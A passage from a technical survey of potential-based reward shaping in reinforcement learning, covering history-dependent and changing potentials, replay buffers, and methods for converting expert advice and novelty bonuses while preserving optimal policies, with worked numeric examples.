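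They tested this on RockSample, where an agent earns 10 for sampling a good rock or leaving the grid and loses 10 for sampling a bad rock. A planner that looks only a few steps ahead tends to leave early because that reward is certain. All three potentials improved the task return at the shortest planning horizons, and none made it significantly worse at longer ones. The most successful one prioritized becoming certain about the rocks before leaving.

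Eck and colleagues state that a policy that is optimal for the shaped reward is also optimal for the original one. This holds for a planner that considers the whole future. For a planner that looks k steps ahead, the shaped return still includes a boundary term, γ^k times the potential of the last belief, which reflects how promising the planner's position is at the end of the plan. The improvement from shaping at short horizons depends on this term.

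*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) combines beliefs with reward machines. The agent learns the machine from experience, and its sensors sometimes report events that did not happen or miss ones that did. After a reading from a coffee sensor, for example, the agent might be 65% sure that it has the coffee. The neural network that chooses actions receives the environment state and the belief over machine states, so its input includes the information that the potential uses.

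The potential of a machine state is the number of machine states minus the length of the shortest path to success, and the program averages this potential over the belief. In the paper's example, the agent is first certain of a state with potential 3, then gives equal probability to another state with potential 3 and to the success state with potential 4. With γ = 0.9, the shaping term is 0.9·3.5 − 3 = 0.15. The guarantee holds even if the belief is inaccurate, because the potential can be any function of what the network observes. Whenever the agent learns a new machine, the program restarts the policy, so values learned under the old potential don't carry over.

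On the coffee task, with sensors that were right 80% or 90% of the time, these agents eventually did as well as agents with a perfect handcrafted machine. Agents with a recurrent network, which can learn to remember earlier observations without a machine, never completed the task consistently. Supplying the missing memory is therefore more dependable than having a network learn it. Allen and colleagues improved recurrent agents by training two value estimates with different λ and penalizing the difference between them, which encourages the network to remember what it needs.

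In Parac and colleagues' example, the potential is nonzero when the task ends. Success has the highest potential, and failure has a potential of minus infinity, which the program replaces with a large negative number. The resulting boundary term favors success, as the task reward does, but it can change how much risk is worth taking. If the substitute is −1,000, a 1% chance of failure lowers the expected return by about 10, while the task reward for success is 1. An agent might then avoid the task. Setting both potentials to zero when the episode ends would remove this problem.

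### Potentials over everything the agent has learned

A potential can also depend on everything the agent has seen during training, across all episodes. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, study such potentials with a Bayes-adaptive MDP, or BAMDP, whose state consists of the physical state and the complete training history. The agent begins with a probability distribution over the tasks it might face and updates that distribution using the history.

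In one of the paper's examples, a caterpillar hatches on a weed. There is a 10% chance that a neighboring bush has better food, but going there uses energy. If the caterpillar checks the bush and comes back, it is in the same place but in a different BAMDP state, because it now knows what is on the bush. A policy for a BAMDP chooses actions based on everything learned so far, so it is a learning algorithm. The optimal policy is the algorithm that explores best on average for that distribution of tasks.

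Lidayan and colleagues prove that a bonus preserves the optimal learning algorithm, whatever the tasks, if and only if it has the difference form over BAMDP states. The "if" part follows from telescoping over the agent's whole lifetime. For the "only if" part, they take a bonus that departs from the difference form by a positive amount Δ on some transition, and construct a task in which a different action is better by Δ/2. The bonus adds Δ to the worse action, which then appears better by Δ/2. As with the 1999 converse, such a bonus may still be harmless in a particular task.

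This result applies to meta-learning, in which an outer algorithm trains a learner on many tasks to be good at learning new ones. Only the outer algorithm receives the shaping terms. Lidayan and colleagues tested this with pairs of slot-machine arms, one paying out 10% of the time and the other 90%. The learner had ten pulls to find and use the better arm. The potential was the number of times it had pulled whichever arm paid out first. Using this potential in difference form helped the outer algorithm find a good learner sooner, and training still converged to the best strategy. When they used the count directly as a reward, the learner kept pulling the first arm that paid out, even if it was the worse one, and never reached the best performance.

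The theorem also implies a limit on the harm to an algorithm that plans only k steps ahead. If potentials and rewards never exceed Φ_max and R_max in size, such an algorithm falls short of the optimum by at most

2γ^k (Φ_max + R_max γ/(1 − γ)).

With γ = 0.9 and both maxima equal to 1, the limit is about 0.1 for a horizon of 50 steps but about 7 for a horizon of 10 steps, so it guarantees little for short-horizon planners like those in RockSample.

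The guarantee is weaker for ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the agent looks for a policy that does well in a single episode. Over an episode of N steps that begins at training step t, the shaping terms add up to

γ^N Φ(hₜ₊ₙ) − Φ(hₜ),

where hₜ₊ₙ is the history when the episode ends. The final potential depends on what the agent learned during the episode, so it can favor one policy over another. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* cancels an episode's shaping terms at its last step. Lidayan and colleagues object that this is unsuitable for a potential that measures knowledge, because what the agent learned is still useful in the next episode.

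The theorem instead requires that the potential never decrease and have an upper limit. Such a potential eventually levels off, so for any small positive number ε, there is a point in training after which it rises by less than ε in total. A policy that maximizes the shaped return after that point has a task return within ε of the best possible. The theorem doesn't establish how long this takes or whether the agent will find such a policy, and earlier in training the shaping terms may favor a worse one.

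These agents usually can't observe the history that the potential uses, just as the one-step learner in the earlier example couldn't observe the subgoal. This matters less late in training, because all recent histories have nearly the same potential, so averaging over them changes little.

The proof also assumes that all episodes have the same length. If lengths vary, a positive final potential favors ending the episode early, even after the potential has stopped changing. Lidayan and colleagues correct this by adding, at the final step, all the shaping terms that the rest of a full-length episode would have contributed.

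One of their tests had 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward, and the potential was the number of different levers the agent had tried. Agents with this potential tried more levers than unshaped agents and still learned to pull the right one every time. Once an agent has tried all the levers, the shaping term with γ = 0.9 is 0.9·100 − 100 = −10 for every pull, so it no longer affects the choice. Agents given a bonus for varied behavior instead kept alternating between the right lever and others until training ended.

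They also compared three ways of using the car's distance from the bottom of the valley in Mountain Car. When this distance was itself the reward, agents learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting reward. Using the distance as a state potential left the best policy unchanged but didn't speed up learning, possibly because the car loses potential each time it rolls back to gain momentum. The third version used a smoothed record of the greatest distance reached so far in training. Rolling back doesn't lower this record, and agents learned to reach the goal sooner than without shaping. Many exploration bonuses don't meet the conditions unless they are modified, because quantities such as the agent's prediction error can fall as well as rise.

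## Potentials that change during training

The potentials in the previous section depended on the agent's history, but the rule for computing them stayed fixed. Many automatic methods revise the rule while the agent learns, for example because they take the potential from value estimates that improve with experience. A state can then have one potential when the agent enters it and another when the agent leaves. The policy invariance guarantee still holds if the shaping reward for leaving a state subtracts the potential used on entry, not the updated one.

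### Pairing arrivals with departures

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended the 1999 theorem to changing potentials. Let Φₜ be the version of the potential in use when the agent arrives in its t-th state, sₜ. The shaping term for the next move is

F = γΦₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) − Φₜ(sₜ).

The discounted terms telescope as before, because each step's term adds the same version of the potential that the next step's term subtracts. After T steps the sum is γ^T Φ_T(s_T) − Φ₀(s₀), regardless of how or why the potential changed.

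Devlin and Kudenko prove their theorem for a run that never ends. Bahrpeyma restates it with the conditions it needs. The potentials must stay within fixed limits throughout training or, if episodes end, the terminal potential must be fixed, normally at zero. Behboudian and colleagues showed, for dynamic potential-based advice, that pairing is also not enough if the potential depends on actions.

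Devlin and Kudenko found that an agent can converge even if its potential never does, contrary to what some researchers had believed. Their agent had to cross a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps, with a reward of −1 per step and 100 at the goal. In one version, the program drew a new random potential between 0 and 50 whenever the agent entered a square. In another, it drew a number between 0 and the square's distance from the goal, which encouraged the agent to move away from the goal. Both kinds of shaping slowed learning, but the agents still learned the 41-step route within 1,000 episodes.

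These random potentials avoided one problem that the subgoal potential in the previous section caused for a one-step learner. Each draw depended at most on the square, not on how the agent had reached it, so the average deduction for leaving a square matched the average credit for entering it. The subgoal potential's credit depended on the route, so averaging the deductions misled the learner.

They also tested two agents in a coordination game with payoffs of 10, 5 and −10. Without shaping, the pair learned the best outcome less than 10% of the time. Random potentials made the best outcome more common because they changed how the agents explored. No pair settled on the −10 outcome, which is not a Nash equilibrium with or without shaping.

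### Using the latest version at both ends

A program that keeps only the latest version of the potential will probably use it for both scores:

F = γΦₜ(sₜ₊₁) − Φₜ(sₜ).

Each term has the difference form when taken alone. But the credit for arriving in sₜ comes from version t − 1, and the deduction for leaving it comes from version t. If the terminal potential is zero, the shaping terms of an episode add up to

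−Φ₀(s₀) + Σ γ^t [Φₜ₋₁(sₜ) − Φₜ(sₜ)],

where the sum runs from t = 1 to T − 1. This sum is a residual. The agent gains wherever a state's potential falls between arrival and departure, and loses wherever it rises.

An agent can exploit this if the changes follow a pattern. Suppose that in the three-state example the potential of B drops from 2 to 1 after the agent arrives there and returns to 2 while the agent is in A. A potential based on how recently the agent visited a state could behave this way. The potential of A stays at 1.

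| Course of action | Latest version at both ends | Paired versions |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.9·2 − 1 = 0.8 | 0.9·2 − 1 = 0.8 |
| B to A | 0.9·1 − 1 = −0.1 | 0.9·1 − 2 = −1.1 |
| Finishing from B, with the task reward | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Looping forever from B | 3.26 | −2 |

When the latest version of the potential is used for both states in a transition, the agent earns more by looping than by finishing. With paired versions, finishing earns 1 more than looping, as in the original task.

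Small changes to the potential do little harm. If no state's potential changes by more than δ per step, the residual is at most γδ/(1 − γ) in size, and the best policy with shaping falls short of the true optimum by at most twice that amount. For γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.001, the shortfall is at most about 0.2. The shortfall shrinks toward zero if the potential converges.

Updating the potential only between episodes removes the residual. Versions t − 1 and t are then identical throughout an episode, so every bracketed term in the sum is zero. The starting state's potential may differ from one episode to the next, but nothing the agent does in the current episode can change it. A task that never ends has no episode boundaries, so the program has to store the potential it computed when the agent arrived at its current state, which is a single number.

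### Fading weights

Designers often want shaping to guide the agent early in training and then disappear. A common way to do this is to multiply the shaping term by a weight wₜ that falls from 1 to 0:

F = wₜ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)].

Here Φ itself is fixed, but the program credits the arrival in sₜ with weight wₜ₋₁ and subtracts the same potential with the smaller weight wₜ. With a terminal potential of zero, an episode's shaping terms add up to

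−w₀Φ(s₀) + Σ γ^t (wₜ₋₁ − wₜ)Φ(sₜ),

again from t = 1 to T − 1. While the weight falls, the agent therefore receives a bonus for spending time in states with high potential. If the potentials are negative, the bonus becomes a penalty, as with the missing discount.

The size of the bonus depends on how quickly the weight falls and how large the potentials are. Suppose the weight falls from 1 to 0 over 1,000 steps, so each step contributes a thousandth of the state's potential. With the usual potentials of 1 and 2, an agent in B gains about 0.013 by looping, far less than the goal's reward of 1. If the potentials are 100 and 200, it gains about 1.33, more than the goal's reward, so it does better by putting off the goal while the weight falls. The bonus stops once the weight reaches zero, but by then the agent may have spent much of its training learning to delay.

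Bahrpeyma gives the correct form:

F = γwₜ₊₁Φ(sₜ₊₁) − wₜΦ(sₜ).

The shaping reward can treat wₜΦ as a changing potential by using γwₜ₊₁Φ(sₜ₊₁) − wₜΦ(sₜ) at each step. The intermediate terms then cancel in the discounted sum over an episode, leaving only −w₀Φ(s₀). None of the schedule-based methods that Bahrpeyma selected for comparison uses this form. A program can also keep the simpler formula, which multiplies the whole shaping term by a single weight, and change that weight only between episodes.

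### Potentials from the agent's own value estimates

The agent's own value estimates can serve as a potential, but early in training they add little to what the agent has already learned. Grześ and Kudenko (2010) addressed this in *Online learning of shaping rewards in reinforcement learning* by having the agent learn a second, simpler value function alongside the main one and use it as the potential.

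*Learning Potential for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning with Tile Coding*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, describes one such algorithm. Tile coding divides the state space into overlapping tiles, and an update for one state changes the estimates for other states in the same tiles. The agent learns its action values with small tiles and the potential with larger ones. Large tiles spread information about a reward over more states, so the potential can guide the agent before its action values reflect that reward.

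When the agent enters a state, the algorithm computes the state's coarse value and uses it in the shaping term. It then updates the coarse estimates, but correctly subtracts the earlier value in the next shaping term. However, it omits the shaping term on the last move of an episode, which is the boundary error that Grześ later corrected. The error was probably minor in these experiments because the coarse learner received only a tenth of the task reward. In the paper's version of Mountain Car, where the two ends of the track give rewards of 1 and −1, the uncanceled potential should be around 0.1 or less.

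In that task, the learned potential improved the total reward over 30 runs. In a car-parking task, it made results more stable but improved the average only when the area was twice the size and the car had farther to travel. A rough map of which regions are valuable may be more useful when the goal is distant.

*Learning Shaping Rewards in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ and Kudenko, 2009) develops a version for the model-based algorithm R-max. The potential comes from a second model of the environment that initially assumes no obstacles and no failed actions, so it starts out optimistic. R-max needs this optimism because its convergence guarantee requires that no potential be lower than the state's true value. Whenever R-max learns enough about a new action, the program recomputes the potential and replans using only the new one, so the final plan contains no shaping rewards from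 older potentials.

Learning a separate potential is harder with neural networks. In *Uniform State Abstraction For Reinforcement Learning*, Burden and Kudenko (2020) found that the approach that uses coarse and fine value functions did not extend well to deep learning. They adapted it to DQN and reported significantly better performance.

Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, use the agent's main value estimates instead of learning a second set. The potential is

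Φ(s) = η max Q(s, a),

where Q is the current estimate and η sets the strength of the shaping. Every update uses the latest estimates for both potentials, so Devlin and Kudenko's theorem does not apply directly. Adamczyk and colleagues instead prove that exact updates of a table converge if η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). Each update then shrinks the largest difference between any two tables to at most |η| + γ(1 + η) times its previous size, and this factor is below 1. The action values converge to

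Q*(s, a) − (η/(1 + η))V*(s),

where Q* and V* are the optimal values without shaping. All actions in a state lose the same amount, so the optimal policy stays the same. The amount subtracted is also the final potential. The theorem as printed gives the final potential as V*/(1 + η), but this conflicts with the paper's own proof and can't be right, because η = 0 has to mean no shaping.

The proven range allows very little shaping. At γ = 0.99, η must be below about 0.005, which makes the final potential at most 0.5% of the state's value. The paper's Atari experiments used the same discount factor, and the best overall η was around 2, about 400 times the limit.

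A one-state example shows how large values of η can fail. Suppose the only move from a state ends the task with a reward of 1. With η = 2, each exact update replaces the estimate V with 1 − 2V, so an estimate that starts at 0 goes to 1, −1, 3, −5 and diverges. A learner that moves only a tenth of the way toward each target replaces V with 0.1 + 0.7V, which settles at 1/3, the value the formula predicts. Small learning steps may therefore be one reason the Atari agents tolerated large η, though the proof does not cover neural networks. Even with exact updates, the proven maximum for η can be too strict. On a 7×7 grid with γ = 0.8, the best η was about three times that maximum and reduced the number of updates needed by roughly 20%.

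The Atari experiments compared shaped and unshaped DQN on 40 games, with 10 million training steps and five runs per setting. For each game, Adamczyk and colleagues chose the best of six nonzero values of η. Shaping improved the score by more than 10% in 21 games, more than doubled it in 5 and lowered it in 6. The median score across games rose from about 45% to 60% on a scale where 100% is human performance. Choosing the best of six settings from the same runs used to measure the gains exaggerates the per-game gains, since a setting may beat the baseline by luck. This problem has less effect on the advantage of η = 2 across all games combined.

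One possible reason for the gains is that shaping makes the differences between action values larger relative to the values themselves. In state B of the three-state example, the unshaped values are 1.00 and 0.81. If learning converges with η = 2, they become 0.33 and 0.14. The difference is still 0.19, but it is more than half the higher value instead of about a fifth. A network whose errors grow with the size of the values it estimates could then rank the actions more reliably.

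### Old transitions in a replay buffer

DQN and many other algorithms store the agent's transitions in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. By the time the learner uses a transition, the potentials of both its states may have changed. Bahrpeyma distinguishes between keeping the original shaping term, recomputing only the next state's potential, and recomputing both potentials.

Suppose the program stored a move from A to B when their potentials were 1 and 2. The potentials have since risen to 2 and 4, and the learner's value for B has adjusted to the new potential and is now 1 − 4 = −3. The table shows the learning target for the stored move. The last column adds back the current potential of A to give the implied task return, which should be 0.9.

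| Treatment of the stored move | Shaping term | Learning target | Implied task return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original shaping term | 0.9·2 − 1 = 0.8 | −1.9 | 0.1 |
| Refresh only the potential of B | 0.9·4 − 1 = 2.6 | −0.1 | 1.9 |
| Recompute both potentials | 0.9·4 − 2 = 1.6 | −1.1 | 0.9 |

Keeping the original shaping term preserves an accurate record of what the agent received, and the terms still telescope along the original run. But a one-step learner that samples transitions at random from the buffer combines the credit from one transition with deductions from others, which may come from different versions of the potential. It can also compare actions that had different potentials subtracted from their returns. Suppose two actions end the episode with returns of 1.0 and 0.8, and the agent last tried the better one when the state's potential was 2 and the worse one when it was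 1.5. The stored totals are −1.0 and −0.7, so the learner prefers the worse action. If the potential settles, this error disappears as new transitions replace the old ones.

Refreshing only the arrival potential breaks the pairing in every stored transition. If every transition in the buffer was stored under the example's old potentials, the learner receives 2.6 for moving from A to B and loses only 0.2 for moving back. Looping forever from B is then worth about 11.3, while finishing is worth −1. The incentive to loop lasts as long as the deductions are out of date.

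Recomputing both potentials with the current version of the potential function gives every sampled transition a shaping reward in the original difference form. The 1999 theorem then applies to the learner's current problem, and each new version of the function defines another problem with the same optimal policies. Müller and Kudenko's method for vision-language models recomputes the potentials for its buffer in this way, though Bahrpeyma does not consider its guarantee verified. If the potential depends on the agent's history, the buffer must also store the memory needed to compute it.

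When a learner adds up rewards over several steps, the program must also handle the potentials consistently. It can keep each transition's original pair of potentials or recompute the whole sequence with one version. If it mixes the two, some intermediate potentials do not cancel.

Bahrpeyma also suggests changing the potential only at intervals and emptying or reweighting the buffer after each change, or limiting how fast the potential can change. Emptying the buffer discards useful data, and slowing the changes reduces the error but doesn't remove it. Bahrpeyma found no controlled experiment that compares these options. On-policy algorithms, which train only on data from the current policy, don't have to choose between them, but their value estimates also take time to adjust to a new potential.

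### The same optimum with a moving target

The values the learner has to estimate change with the potential, even when every version of the problem has the same optimal policies. Wiewiora's equivalence implies that, for a tabular learner with a fixed potential, the sum Q' + Φ changes during training exactly as an unshaped learner's table would. If the program then raises Φ(s) by 0.5 and uses the new potential for both states in each transition, the sum jumps by 0.5 for every action in s. This has the same effect as adding 0.5 to all of an unshaped learner's entries for that state.

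In state B, this raises the unshaped values from 1.00 for the goal and 0.81 for the detour through A to 1.50 and 1.31. The agent goes to the goal, and if the learner fully replaces the old entry, the goal's value returns to 1.00. The detour now has the higher value, so the agent tries it until its value has also fallen to 0.81. Raising a potential prompts the agent to retry the actions in that state, and a potential that keeps rising can keep the agent exploring. Lowering the potential by 0.5 instead reduces the values to 0.50 and 0.31. The first visit to the goal restores its value to 1.00, so the agent has no reason to try the detour.

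A program could prevent these disturbances by subtracting each change in the potential from the learner's table of values. But the learner would then behave as if the potential had never changed, because a new version can influence it only through these disturbances. A changing potential can therefore guide exploration only by temporarily distorting the learner's values. Devlin and Kudenko point out that no set of starting values can reproduce this guidance, since nobody knows when training begins how the potential will change.

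Potentials taken from value estimates add a feedback loop. An error in a state's estimated value changes its potential, which changes the shaped rewards from which the learner estimates values. Bahrpeyma suggests calculating the potential from a target network, a delayed copy of the value network that many algorithms use to keep learning stable, and updating it less often than the main estimates. Bahrpeyma presents this as a design suggestion, not an established solution. Adamczyk and colleagues also expected a target network to help, but the current network worked much better in their experiments.

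### Including the learner in the state

A potential taken from a value network depends on the network's weights, which are not part of the task's state. If a potential follows a fixed schedule, adding time to the state is enough to make the shaped problem an MDP. For a value-based potential, the state would have to include the network's weights and perhaps also the replay buffer and the current policy. Bahrpeyma warns that a guarantee for this enlarged process does not imply that the optimal policies of the original MDP stay the same.

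The warning is justified for claims about learning. In the enlarged process, a policy can choose actions based on everything the learner contains, so it resembles the learning algorithms in Lidayan and colleagues' BAMDPs. A theorem about the best such policy doesn't show that Q-learning with a particular network will find a good policy for the task. Standard convergence proofs also assume that each state-action pair has a fixed value to learn, but here that value changes as the network changes.

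The shaping terms in an episode still add up to −Φ₀(s₀), however the network's weights change along the way, if the program sets the terminal potential to zero and uses the same version of the potential when it adds a state's value and when it subtracts it. Shaping therefore changes the expected returns of any two policies by the same amount if they start the episode with the same network, even if their actions affect later versions of the potential.

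This argument covers one episode at a time. The potential of the starting state in the next episode depends on what the agent has learned so far. If a successful episode raises that potential from 0 to 1, the next episode's shaped return is lower by 1 for the same behavior. This reduction does not affect an ordinary learner, because it maximizes the return of each episode separately. But in meta-learning, an outer algorithm that adds up shaped returns over many episodes could favor a learner that keeps its value estimates low. Lidayan and colleagues' construction avoids this by making the shaping terms telescope over the agent's whole lifetime.

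## Converting arbitrary advice and exploration bonuses

Advice and exploration bonuses usually come as rewards rather than potentials. An expert may want to reward the agent for taking a certain action, and a novelty bonus rewards it for reaching unfamiliar states. Several methods convert such rewards automatically and are intended to leave the optimal policies unchanged. The earliest one discussed here fails because its shaping term gradually turns back into the raw advice. Later methods can work, but each relies on a condition that an ordinary state potential doesn't need.

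### Learning a potential from advice

Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, wanted experts to be able to specify the shaping reward directly. Their method, dynamic potential-based advice, looks for a potential whose differences equal the advice. Let R†(s, a) be the advice, for example 1 for a recommended action and 0 for any other. While the agent learns its action values Q', the program learns a second value function, Φ, from the negated advice −R†. Once Φ is accurate, it satisfies on average

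Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γΦ(s', a'),

which we can rearrange as

γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a).

The left side is look-ahead advice, and the right side is the reward the expert wanted to give. Φ changes during training, so the shaping term uses the version from each visit:

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s', a') − Φₜ(s, a).

With look-ahead advice, the agent normally has to add the potential back when it chooses an action. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that their method makes this unnecessary. The shaping terms, summed from the start of a run, leave only −Φ₀(s, a). If Φ starts at zero, the agent seems to have nothing to add back and can take the action with the highest Q'.

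Behboudian and colleagues found the error in this argument. The sum leaves −Φ₀ only for the first state and action of the run. For an action at step t, the sum starts at step t and leaves −Φₜ(s, a), the current potential, which by then reflects the advice. The agent therefore has to choose the action with the highest Q'(s, a) + Φₜ(s, a), regardless of Φ's initial values.

The method's equation also shows why the method is unsafe without this correction. Once Φ has converged, the average shaping reward is R†, so the agent maximizes the task reward plus the raw advice. Φ(s, a) is the negative of the discounted advice the agent expects to collect after taking action a, so subtracting it from an action's value adds that advice to the value.

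### Bad advice in a small grid

Behboudian and colleagues demonstrated the failure in a two-by-two grid. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, every other move gave 0, and γ was 0.3. An episode ended at the goal or after 100 steps. A bad expert gave the agent 1 point for moving away from the goal.

Suppose the agent is next to the goal. It can finish, or it can move to the far corner for 1 point and come back for 0 points. Moving back and forth forever earns 1 + 0.3² + 0.3⁴ + …, or 1/(1 − 0.09), which is about 1.10.

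| Course of action | Task return | Converged Φ | Shaped value Q' | Q' + Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Move back and forth forever | 0 | −1.10 | 1.10 | 0 |

Looping has the higher shaped value, although its task return is 0. In the loop, Φ is −1.10 for moving away and −0.33 for coming back. The shaping terms are therefore 0.3·(−0.33) + 1.10 = 1 and 0.3·(−1.10) + 0.33 = 0, which match the advice. The advantage of looping is small here only because γ is small. With γ = 0.9, the loop would be worth about 5.3.

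In the experiment, averaged over 50 runs, agents using the original method did not converge to the optimal policy, whether they started out taking random actions 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. Agents that added Φₜ back did converge to it.

The original experiments had tested only good advice. In one, agents had to cross a 20×20 grid from the top left corner to the bottom right, and the advice gave 1 point for every move right or down. Reaching the goal also earned 1, and γ was 0.99. When agents received these points as a plain reward, they took longer and longer to reach the goal during training. Moving right and then back left forever earns a discounted return of about 50, whereas the shortest route to the goal earns no more than 34, including the points collected on the way.

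Agents with the learned potential reached the goal sooner than unshaped agents, and Harutyunyan and colleagues concluded that the method avoids such loops. But these agents would have had the same incentive to loop once Φ had converged. Since Φ starts at zero, so does the shaping reward, which approaches the advice only gradually. The 100 episodes of training may have been too few for the incentive to appear.

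Their other test was Cart Pole, with episodes of up to 10,000 steps. With the same discount factor for all methods, agents with the learned potential balanced the pole for an average of 8,662 steps at the end of training, compared with 6,357 for agents that received the advice as a plain reward and 5,115 for agents without shaping. This is strong evidence that good advice can help, but it does not show that the method is safe. As Harutyunyan and colleagues point out, a loop that collects reward can be useful in this task, because the aim is to keep going as long as possible.

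### The corrected method

Adding Φₜ back makes the method safe but removes the benefit of good advice. Behboudian and colleagues repeated the small-grid experiment with an expert who rewarded moves toward the goal. The corrected agents eventually found the optimal policy but learned more slowly than agents without advice.

They attribute this to a delay between the two value functions. Suppose all values start at zero and Φ moves a tenth of the way toward its target at each update. The agent takes a recommended action for the first time and reaches a state it has never visited. Both potentials in the shaping term are still 0, so the agent receives no shaping reward, and Q' stays at 0. The program then lowers Φ for the recommended action to −0.1. When the agent next visits the first state, Q' + Φ is −0.1 for the action the expert recommended and 0 for the others, so the agent avoids the recommended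 action.

Φ keeps falling as it learns from the negated advice, so the correction repeatedly steers the agent away from the advised actions.

### Fading the advice

Behboudian and colleagues proposed a simpler alternative, policy-invariant explicit shaping, or PIES. The agent learns Q from the task reward alone and learns Φ from the negated advice, as before. It then chooses the action with the highest

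Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a).

Since −Φ is the advice the agent expects to collect, the second term favors actions the expert would reward in the long run. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. From then on the agent is an ordinary Sarsa learner, so it can still find the optimal policy if enough training and exploration remain. Because the advice is never added to the reward, the fading weight leaves no residual in the reward.

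In the small grid with the bad expert, finishing scores 1 and looping scores 1.10ξ, so an agent with accurate estimates prefers to finish as soon as ξ falls below about 0.91. But if the advice is worth much more than the task reward, ξ has to fall almost to zero before the agent's behavior improves.

PIES agents found the optimal policy with the bad expert. With the good expert, they learned faster than unshaped agents, although the small grid left little room for improvement. They also learned faster than both unshaped and corrected agents when given good advice in the 20×20 grid and in Cart Pole.

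These results depended partly on choosing C to suit the advice. In the small grid, the best C was 5 for bad advice, so the advice disappeared after five episodes, and 50 for good advice. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good has to compromise, because fading it slowly prolongs the harm if it is bad and fading it quickly cuts short the benefit if it is good.

### Bonuses for novelty

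Exploration bonuses are also known as intrinsic motivation. A simple one shrinks each time the agent revisits a state. Random network distillation (RND) extends the idea to tasks with too many states to count. RND trains one neural network to predict the output of another whose weights are random and fixed. The prediction error is large for unfamiliar observations, and the agent receives this error as a bonus.

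Exploration bonuses can distract the agent from its task. In the "noisy TV" problem, an agent that seeks out surprising observations stays in front of a screen showing random images, because it can never learn to predict them. A potential for such bonuses also has to account for history, since the bonus for reaching a state depends on where the agent has been and how much the prediction network has learned.

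Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, begin by noting that any bonus can be written as a potential difference. Let Uₜ be the discounted sum of all bonuses from step t to the end of the episode. The bonus at step t is then

Fₜ = Uₜ − γUₜ₊₁,

which is γΦₜ₊₁ − Φₜ with Φₜ = −Uₜ. The program doesn't have to calculate this potential, because it already has the difference, which is the bonus itself. Dynamic potential-based advice learns an estimate of the same potential.

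Writing a bonus as a difference in potentials isn't enough to preserve the optimal policy. The potential includes all future bonuses, which depend on what the agent does next, so different actions have different potentials. The conversion must also prevent the agent from gaining from these differences.

### Subtracting the bonus at the end

Their method, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), takes back the bonuses at the end of the episode. The agent receives them as usual until the last step. There the program withholds the last bonus and subtracts all the earlier ones, enlarged to make up for discounting. In an episode of N steps, the final shaping term is

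−Σ γ^(n−(N−1)) Fₙ,

where the sum runs from n = 0 to N − 2. The discounted bonuses of every episode then add up to zero.

In the three-state example, the agent starts in B, the goal is worth 1, γ is 0.9, and the first visit to A earns a one-time milestone bonus of 0.5. With the raw bonus, the detour through A is worth 0.5 + 0.81 = 1.31, more than going straight to the goal. PBIM subtracts 0.5/0.81, or about 0.62, when the agent reaches the goal two steps later. The detour is then worth 0.5 + 0.81·(1 − 0.62) = 0.81, its original task return.

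From any step t, the remaining bonuses plus the final deduction equal the negative of the bonuses the agent has already collected, adjusted for discounting. Nothing the agent does from then on can change this amount, so the best action stays the same. The proof requires that no bonus depend on actions the agent takes later. Bonuses based on visit counts or RND meet this condition, but empowerment, which measures how strongly the agent's actions can influence future states, generally doesn't.

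The proof compares actions that follow the same history, but a learner may not be able to observe that history. As with the subgoal potential, a one-step learner that can't tell how much bonus it has collected averages the final deduction over all the ways of reaching the last state, so it overvalues routes with large bonuses.

PBIM can also mislead an agent early in training. If all bonuses are positive, the agent receives small rewards throughout the episode and then a large penalty at the end. It may learn that places it reaches late in an episode are bad, even though these are often the places it most needs to explore. A normalized version of PBIM subtracts the average bonus at every step before the last, so the bonuses and the final deduction both average around zero. The final deduction also cancels the effect of subtracting the average, which could otherwise change the optimal policy.

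### Subtracting the bonus after a delay

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* extends PBIM to a whole family of methods called generalized reward matching, or GRM. The designer chooses a matching function m, where m(t, i) is the share of the bonus from step i that the program subtracts at step t. The shaping term becomes

F'ₜ = Fₜ − Σ γ^(i−t) m(t, i)Fᵢ,

where i runs from 0 to t. For each bonus, the shares must add up to 1 by the end of the episode, and the program can't subtract a bonus before the agent has received it. As with PBIM, the bonuses themselves must not depend on later actions. The paper proves that every matching function that meets these conditions preserves the optimal policies.

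Its experiments subtract each bonus after a fixed delay of D steps, or at the end of the episode if that comes first. With D = 0 the bonus disappears immediately, and with a delay as long as the episode the method is PBIM. With D = 1 the usual shaping term is

Fₜ − Fₜ₋₁/γ,

which is look-back advice with the bonus as the potential.

After a long delay, the agent may not connect the deduction with the bonus that caused it, so the bonus can guide exploration for longer. But the deduction grows with the delay and may fall in a different part of the task. A short delay keeps deductions small, but the agent may soon learn that the bonuses are worthless. With D = 1 and equal bonuses at successive steps, the agent receives a small penalty, about 0.5% of the bonus at γ = 0.995. The penalty is largest in the least familiar areas, although entering such an area from a familiar one still gives a positive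 reward.

### Tests in small environments

The paper tested these methods on the 8×8 version of DoorKey, the grid world with a locked door. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, and each episode lasted at most 640 steps. The agent received a bonus of α/n on its nth visit within an episode to each combination of position and key possession. The agent was a recurrent network trained with PPO for 10 million steps.

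This bonus can encourage the agent to delay reaching the goal. Suppose the agent can reach the goal in one move and has been on its current square for n steps. Waiting one more step earns a bonus of α/(n + 1) and lowers the value of the goal by 1 − γ. In the mildest setting, with α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, waiting never increases the return. With γ = 0.995, waiting increases the return when n is at most 2 for α = 0.02, and when n is at most 3 for α = 0.025.

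The table gives the average number of steps per episode at the end of training. "Failed" means the agent usually didn't reach the goal before the time limit. The last column shows how many million training steps the agent needed to converge in the hardest setting.

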